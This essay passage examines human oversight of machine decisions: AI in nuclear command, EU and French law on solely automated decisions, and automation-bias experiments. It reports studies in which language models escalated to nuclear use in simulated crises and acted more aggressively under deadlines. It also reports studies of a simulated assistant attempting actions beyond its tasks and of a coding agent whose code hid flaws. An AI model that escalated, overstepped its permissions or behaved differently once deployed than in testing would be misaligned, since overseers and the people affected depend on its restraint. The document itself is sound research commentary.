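This could happen, for example, if two nuclear-armed countries were fighting a conventional war and one of them was watching the other's mobile missile launchers.

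1. **Sensing.** Image-recognition software reports that 40 launchers have left their bases. Most of them are really supply lorries under the same camouflage netting.
2. **Assessing.** A language model combines this count with a second report, which also points to a nuclear launch. A human analyst reads the draft and approves it. Neither the analyst nor the model notices that the second report was itself based on the count of 40.
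3. **Choosing.** Planning software ranks three strikes on the launchers and estimates that they will be ready to fire in 20 minutes. Waiting is not on the list.
4. **Authorising.** The president asks a few questions and orders the smallest strike.
5. **Executing.** Crews confirm that the order is genuine and launch.

The mistake in the second step can be large. Suppose the chance of an enemy launch was 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) before either report, and such a report is eight times as likely if the enemy is preparing to launch as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 percent. Two independent reports would raise them to 64 to 19, about 77 percent. But the second report only repeats the first, so the president hears that a launch is likely when the probability is still about 30 percent.

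This strike would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because the president made the decision. It might also satisfy the broader Western pledge, since an analyst approved the assessment and crews carried out the order. The broader wording helps only if "involvement" means that the person could have found the mistake. Human staffs also count the same evidence twice without AI, but software makes the process faster and may make it harder to trace how the original image reached the president's briefing.

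It is hard to tell how closely practice matches this. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Kimball reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse vast streams of data. Both statements could be true, because the command does a great deal of analysis outside the systems that carry launch orders, but outsiders cannot see where the boundary between the two lies.

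### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries to see how they handle a crisis. In each run, copies of the same model controlled all eight. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

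All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, and they tended to start arms races. They rarely launched nuclear strikes. The model most prone to doing so was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and one of the reasons it gave for using nuclear weapons was essentially that it had them. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

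Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Every turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose its actual one from a ladder of options running from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

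At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model surrendered or made a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it only through simulated accidents, in which the game replaced the chosen move with a more severe one.

Payne's most useful finding for nuclear command may be that deadlines can change a model's behavior. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them. In games with a known final turn, it was far more aggressive and won 75 percent. A model that seems cautious in testing might therefore give very different advice to a president with 20 minutes to decide.

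Neither study shows what a government's system would do. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the same three models played all of them, and the scenarios put both sides under heavy pressure. A model may also treat a game as a contest to win, since nobody dies in it. Payne did not run human players through the same games, so the 95 percent cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. The companies have since released stronger models, which could behave better or worse. Both studies also had the model make the leader's decisions, which the pledges already rule out. The studies are better read as a warning about relying on a model's advice in a crisis without testing the model under the same pressure.

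### The case for using AI

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. The systems that detect missiles are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor readings could have caught the false missile counts at once. Faster processing could also leave the president more of the few minutes available to decide. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in nuclear command brings opportunities as well as risks. Despite his doubts, Shanahan sees clear value in using AI for weapon safety and security.

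Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train a model on. RSIS points out that a system might do well in simulations and still fail in a crisis, and that an enemy could tamper with its training data. These risks support letting software raise doubts about a warning, but not letting it confirm an attack, because submarines can still retaliate if the software wrongly doubts a real one. The president may also not get to use the time the software saves, if commanders come to expect a quicker answer.

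A few people want to automate the nuclear response. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed this in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), whose title uses the nickname of the Soviet Perimeter system. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. An AI system would detect the attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces, using "predetermined response decisions" that a person had made beforehand.

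Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea within weeks, saying that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. The submarines are again the strongest argument against it, because a country that can retaliate tomorrow does not need a machine to retaliate in five minutes. An automatic system would also have no duty officer to notice that the numbers made no sense. The president would have chosen the response years earlier, without knowing what would happen, which is what the National Security Council warned against in 1948.

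The proposal also shows a weakness in the narrower pledges. A government with such a system could claim that it had kept "human control over the decision" because a president had approved the response in advance, even though it could hardly claim that a human was in the loop when the response was carried out.

A government might want to keep that possibility open to make its nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could do this, because a leader who hands the launch to a machine cannot easily back down, which gives an opponent more reason to believe the threat. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), they tested this argument on British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and found some evidence for it. They consider such systems extremely dangerous. But if their argument is right,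 a promise never to build one gives up something of military value, which makes the promise more significant but also more tempting to break.

### What anyone could check

Outsiders can check what governments have said and how they voted, but not whether they keep their promises. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show which program wrote part of a president's briefing. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice.

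Kimball wants states to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems and to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. An inspector could in principle confirm the disconnection by tracing cables, but no nuclear power is likely to admit a foreign inspector, and software could be changed after the visit. Physical disconnection also wouldn't prevent a misleading assessment from reaching the president through a human adviser.

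Other measures would not need foreign inspectors. Shanahan proposes that US security leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the hypothetical crisis, a label showing that both reports relied on the same image count would have helped more than another signature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for dangers that AI might introduce. Each government has a selfish reason to do this, because a false warning could lead to its own destruction too, but its rivals would have to accept the results without verifying them.

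Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the research centre thinks cooperation on AI in the nuclear domain may now be easier than on other nuclear questions. It has started a project to find measures that both China and the United States might accept.

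## How did human decision become a requirement in civilian law?

European courts enforce a civilian rule against leaving grave decisions to machines, whereas no court can enforce the nuclear powers' promises about AI. The rule limits "solely automated decisions", which a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, such as refusing a loan. Its documented origins are in a French scandal about government files, not in military rules, although civilian and military rules now share some vocabulary.

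### What the French were afraid of

In March 1974, the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identifier. According to Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté*, people imagined an all-powerful administration watching everyone, like Big Brother in Orwell's *1984*. The government halted new links between files and appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

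The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found that computers had so far done little damage to freedom in France, but it worried about the future. It was uneasy that people believed computers never make mistakes. It warned that a computer is not surprised when its data are wrong or its reasoning is unfair, and that those who use its results usually have an interest in presenting them as authoritative. The commission accepted that computers could inform a decision, or make one that was bound to be automatic anyway, but it thought that relying on them entirely to judge human situations would be an abdication.

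In 1975 the commission also described how an official's control could become nominal even though the official still signed the decision. Specialists who build a complicated model soon seem to know more than anyone else, and the responsible official, who usually cannot analyze the model, has only common sense with which to question it. The builders might even have slanted the model without the official's knowledge. The commission wanted officials to treat such models as one tool among several, and builders to disclose their data and reasoning.

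Parliament adopted the law in December 1977, and it took effect as the data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. Administrative and private decisions of this kind may not be based solely on an automated profile of the person, and court decisions may not be based on one even in part. Article 3 lets people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

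The government's draft covered only courts and public administration, but Parliament extended it to private companies, according to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020). A 1977 Senate report referred to "crime coefficients" in the United States and to a flight from responsibility in the face of the computer, though it acknowledged that human judges also make mistakes. The French rule would probably have stopped Wisconsin's judges from basing any part of a sentence on the COMPAS risk score. France has kept that rule. When Parliament revised the law, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated it for court decisions.

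### From Paris to Brussels

Few other countries copied the French rule until the European Community took it up. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive with a similar provision, because it feared that powerful institutions would judge people solely on their "data shadow" and leave them no say. Its revised proposal of 1992 added a concern close to automation bias, that decision-makers may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

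The Commission gave everyday examples in 1992. An employer could not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a withdrawal that exceeded the customer's credit limit, because the refusal did not involve a judgement of anyone's personality. A lender could approve loans automatically, but it had to protect people with bad scores, for example by delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

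Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of their personal characteristics. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, thought such decisions were still far from widespread. Legislators had acted well before the problem was common, which is unusual for technology law.

The French law and the European directive came before both the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and the campaign against such weapons, so they cannot derive from either. Nuclear command could have influenced them, since the US president's authority over the bomb had been official policy since 1948, but the drafting history is evidence against this because it concerns files, credit, jobs and courts. The 1975 commission included military applications in a list of uses for computers, but only to observe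 that these uses did not all affect freedom equally. Celeste and De Gregorio's chapter in *Digital Humanism* also traces the European rule to constitutional values.

Separate origins seem by far the best explanation. The French senators of 1977 and the Californian who sued over launch on warning in the 1980s had similar fears that people would use computers to avoid responsibility. Both probably had this fear because large institutions had started to rely on computers, so neither needed to borrow it from the other.

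### Where the words crossed over

In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and campaign groups, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines listed "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" as ways to oversee an AI system, and added "human-in-command", the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system.

The phrase "human in the loop" is weak evidence of a link to the weapons debate, because engineers had long used it. The contrast between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is better evidence, since drone planners and the campaign against autonomous weapons had made it familiar. The expert group certainly knew about that campaign, because its guidelines discuss lethal autonomous weapons as a concern. An earlier link is the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, which called for a human-in-command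 approach and supported a ban on autonomous weapons in the same 2017 opinion.

The terms changed meaning as they moved from military to civilian use. In the EU guidelines, a human on the loop can intervene while engineers are designing the system and then monitors how it runs. Unlike the US Air Force's supervisor, this person might not be able to stop a particular decision. The guidelines also say that having a human in the loop, able to intervene in every decision cycle, is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, a view that would seem strange to a nuclear planner.

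The guidelines then influenced the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose preamble cites them and repeats their principle of human oversight. However, Article 14, which contains the duty itself, uses none of the loop terms. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Djeffal describes a similar separation at the United Nations, which holds one meeting in Geneva on AI for good in the spring and another on autonomous weapons in the autumn. So there is fair evidence that civilian policymakers borrowed some military vocabulary, but very little evidence that they borrowed a military rule.

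### What counts as a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company or authority may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The European Parliament had wanted a broader restriction, on profiling that led "solely or predominantly" to significant decisions, but "predominantly" was dropped during negotiations.

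The rule's scope therefore depends on the word "solely". If any human participation were enough, a company could escape the rule by paying someone to press a button. Bygrave had argued that, under the old directive, a decision is still solely automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before making it official. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, France's Council of State also recommended in 2014 confirming that human intervention must be real, not merely formal.

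The Article 29 Working Party, a body of Europe's data protection regulators, adopted much the same test in its *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2018). Human involvement must be more than token. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this requirement in April 2023 to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a specialist team in Kraków had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. The appeal court also treated Ola's "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions, although assigning a score does not in itself dismiss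 a driver.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to scores in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman whom a lender had turned down wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA had officially made no decision. The court also settled an old dispute among scholars by ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

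### One loan refusal

Suppose someone applies to an online bank for an 8,000-euro loan. A credit bureau scores the applicant 41 out of 100, and the bank's software rejects everyone below 50. An employee must confirm each rejection on a screen that shows a name, the score and a button. The employee reviews 210 cases a day, spending an average of two minutes on each.

1. **Does the decision matter enough?** Yes. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
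2. **Did a person really take part?** No. The employee cannot see the applicant's income or approve anyone below 50, so there is nothing to decide, however carefully the employee reads the screen. The bank has made a solely automated decision.
3. **Is there an exception?** The bank might argue that automation is necessary for the contract. The regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and a bank that could have a loan officer look at the file might lose. Explicit consent would be safer for the bank, if the applicant had a real choice.
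4. **What can the applicant do?** If the bank relies on either of those exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. Suppose the low score came from an unpaid phone bill that belonged to a previous tenant. A reviewer who is able to correct the mistake might then approve the loan. The applicant has a right to the review, not to the money.

Suppose the bank improves the second step, so that loan officers see the whole file, take 20 minutes over it and may approve anyone. The bank's decision would probably no longer be solely automated, but the bureau's score might still count as a solely automated decision. The bank plainly draws strongly on the score if officers approve 3 of every 1,000 applicants below 50, but that is much harder to say if they approve 300. The Court of Justice gave no figure. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led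 to refusal.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that the officers are careless, since the score might be good at predicting who will not repay. The ruling avoids this problem because its test depends on how much influence the score has, regardless of its accuracy.

Applicants have gained other rights since then. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in the case of an Austrian woman whose credit rating kept her from getting a 10-euro-a-month phone contract, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if it doesn't rely "solely" on it.

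### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act applies from the design of the system, earlier than the GDPR, which applies once somebody has made a decision. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules, while other governments mostly issued guidelines and recommendations.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the user to carry out.

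The provider must then enable the people doing the overseeing, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things. For the bank's software, they would be roughly these:

- **Understand the system and monitor it.** The loan officer should know, for instance, that the software works badly for people who have recently moved to the country, and should be able to notice if rejections suddenly double.
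- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The Act names the bias and singles out systems that recommend decisions to people.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** An officer has to know whether "41" means a 41 percent chance of repayment or a place in a ranking.
- **Disregard or reverse the output.** The officer must be able to approve the loan anyway, or decide not to use the software for that case.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** This means a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt safely. For credit software, the bank needs some other way to handle applications afterwards, or nobody will want to press it.

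The duty on automation bias is the oddest, because an officer who is aware of the bias may still have it. A provider can put a warning on the screen or show officers the file before the score, but it can only enable them to remain aware of the bias.

The provider also cannot give a bank employee more time or authority. That falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), Springlex's reproduction of the Act's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employee with the button would not meet this requirement because they lack authority. Two minutes per case might count as a lack of support, although the Act sets no minimum time.

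Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the areas where a false match can do the most damage.

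The rule resembles the military's two-person rule, but the military keeps the pair together so that each can watch the other. The Act requires the two people checking a biometric match to verify it separately, which is usually better for catching honest mistakes. However, its preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator, who may already believe the match is correct. The preamble does not mention weapons, and the rule is more likely related to the "four-eyes principle", under which European banks have long required a second person to approve important transactions.

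### What the omnibus changed

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. Its AI part became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The compliance deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council's summary of the main amendments lists no change to human oversight itself. Until the rules apply, a person refused a loan must rely mainly on data protection and consumer credit law.

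The other part of the package would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission wanted to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, and to let a company treat one as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would have removed the main objection to the bank's argument in the third step above. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer framed the rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions for automated decisions would have remained, but a company could have met the necessity condition by showing little more than convenience.

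Member states seem to have agreed with the critics. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among them left out the change. The matter is not settled, because the data protection proposal was still going through the legislative process when the Council approved the AI part in late June, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### Britain, California and Washington

Britain has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows solely automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. But the act also puts the regulators' test into law by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers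 can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules define human involvement more precisely than the EU or Britain does. Only some lenders are subject to them, because California's privacy act exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law covers.

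US federal law has no general rule requiring private organisations to have a person make their decisions. Federal lending law requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal but not to have a person make it. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to have suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had also told agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions and have a human decide instead, where practicable.

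| Rule | When it applies | What the person must be able to do | If no person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | Forbidden, with three exceptions |
| Britain, 2025 act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not defined in detail | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
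| California, from 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on loans, housing, education, jobs or health care | Interpret the output, review it with other relevant information and change the decision | Allowed with notice, and usually a right to opt out or appeal to a person |
| US federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Provide oversight suited to the use | Allowed subject to risk controls, with human review and appeal when appropriate |

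In the first three, a company that involves a qualified person avoids most of these duties. This rewards good human review, but also review that only looks good, and someone refused a loan can rarely tell which they got. Uber's drivers had to go to an appeal court to find out which kind of review they had received.

### Does the requirement make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks requiring human oversight of algorithms is the wrong approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some required meaningful human input.

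Green's first objection is that research suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. The second is that if oversight does not work, requiring it does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. A government can answer complaints about a biased or inaccurate algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official also takes the blame when the algorithm fails.

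When the Wisconsin court ruled on COMPAS, for example, it knew about doubts over the score's accuracy and fairness. It still allowed judges to use the score, with written warnings, partly because they were free to reject it. Without that freedom, the court would have had to decide whether the score was good enough for sentencing at all.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that kind of decision and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Some proposals would fail at the first step, whatever oversight they included, because the system should not exist at all.

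Others would rather fix the human role. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who listed the reasons for putting a person in the loop, want lawmakers to specify what that person is for and then regulate the person and machine as one system. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2023 that the AI Act should treat human overseers with "institutionalised distrust", meaning that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and check their work as well as the machine's. On this view, the bank should measure how often its loan officers catch planted errors, and change their screens or workload if they miss too many.

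The two sides are closer than they sound, since Green's demand for evidence would also improve the loan officers' position. They differ on what to do until that evidence exists. Green would keep an agency from using the system, while the repairers would generally accept imperfect oversight and try to improve it. For a benefits agency that wants to accuse people of fraud, requiring evidence first seems right, because errors made while the agency improves its oversight would harm those people. It is less obviously right where officials already decide badly without software, because waiting would leave their mistakes in place.

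Green's argument is also weaker when a person is required for reasons other than accuracy. The French rule for courts would make sense even if the software predicted behaviour better than any judge, because sentencing someone is an exercise of public authority and a judge has to answer for it. But having a judge answer for the sentence does not ensure that it is more accurate, so a government that requires a judge for this reason should not offer the judge's signature as proof that the software is safe.

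## Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Green's first objection to human oversight is that people cannot do the job, a claim psychologists have been testing since the 1990s. In their experiments, people catch some of a machine's mistakes, miss many others and overturn some of its correct answers. A reviewer who catches nearly half of the mistakes can still make the results worse by overturning too many correct answers.

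### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known early experiment, in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the computer could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

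Of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the research, says that students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted the instruction each time. Researchers call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

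Students who had the computer still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. But the computer alone was right about 88 events, so the students checking it added almost nothing, even though the screen showed everything they needed to catch all 12 mistakes.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed two decades of experiments and found automation bias in experienced operators as well as novices.

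### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden picture. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After receiving the AI's advice, about 20 percent of people with the least background in AI switched, compared with 25 percent of those with a moderate background and 16 percent of those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people most willing to follow it, though the advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake.

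A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI was wrong in one of the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, so the cadets do not seem to have simply distrusted the machine.

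Military training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the groups differed in other ways and took the survey three years apart. The AI was also wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field such a system. The experiment therefore cannot show how alert the cadets would be if mistakes were rare.

### Why mistakes get through

People pay less attention when a machine rarely makes mistakes. Someone who has checked 99 correct recommendations will expect the next one to be correct too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes a more accurate machine makes.

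Workload makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the cockpit experiment. Repetition can have a similar effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving an AI agent's actions may be tired rather than satisfied with them.

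People also anchor on the machine's answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 to 46 percent of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

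Overruling a machine can also be socially risky, because a person who rejects good advice has to answer for it alone, while one who follows bad advice can put part of the blame on the machine. The evidence for this mechanism is less direct. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and going along with a machine can feel like inaction. In the cockpit experiment, students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility made more errors.

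### Does the person add anything?

To show whether people catch a machine's mistakes, an experiment has to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

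The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they were right 69 percent of the time, less often than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works worst when the machine outperforms an institution's staff, which is also when the institution has the most reason to adopt it.

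Generative AI has not changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from far fewer comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

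### Overseeing an AI agent

AI agents make oversight harder because they produce finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent to write small programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden flaws. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the flaws and beginners 17 percent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

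In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

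Another group set general rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they usually said yes. Participants in both groups felt they had a lot of control.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that matched their real jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had a chatbot's help. The doctors were therefore probably not copying its assessments,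 but this does not show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

Laboratory figures may exaggerate automation bias among skilled professionals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real workplaces. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the outcome.

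### When review adds mistakes

A fairly good reviewer can add more mistakes than they remove. In a hypothetical case, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 percent of the wrong ones, which removes 20 mistakes and leaves 30, but also overturns 5 percent of the 950 correct ones, which adds about 48. The total is about 78 mistakes, compared with 50 without review.

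The table changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations that remain | Correct ones overturned | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Original reviewer | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong ones | 10 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| Reviewer overturns only 1 percent of correct ones | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| Reviewer sees only the 200 riskiest cases, which include 40 of the wrong ones | 34 | 8 | 42 |

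Overturning fewer correct recommendations would make review worthwhile, because they outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, but doubling the share of mistakes the reviewer catches would not be enough. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of mistakes has to overturn fewer than about 2.1 percent of correct recommendations to fix more mistakes than they introduce. An institution could get closer to that rate by checking every reversal before it takes effect.

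Review also becomes worthwhile if the machine makes more mistakes. The original reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes whenever more than about 11 percent of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

Yan's participants did little better than the invented reviewer. They blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted actions and 6 percent of the necessary ones. If 50 of 1,000 actions were unwanted, those rates would result in about 76 mistakes, counting both unwanted actions allowed and necessary ones blocked. In the experiment, 39 percent of the actions were unwanted, so the same rates halved the number of mistakes compared with allowing every action.

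These totals treat every mistake as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If acting on a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the original reviewer would prevent 200 units of harm and cause 47.5. Falsely accusing someone of fraud may well be that much worse than missing a real case. But an institution that relies on this argument should be able to say how much worse one mistake is than the other.

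### More cancers found in Sweden

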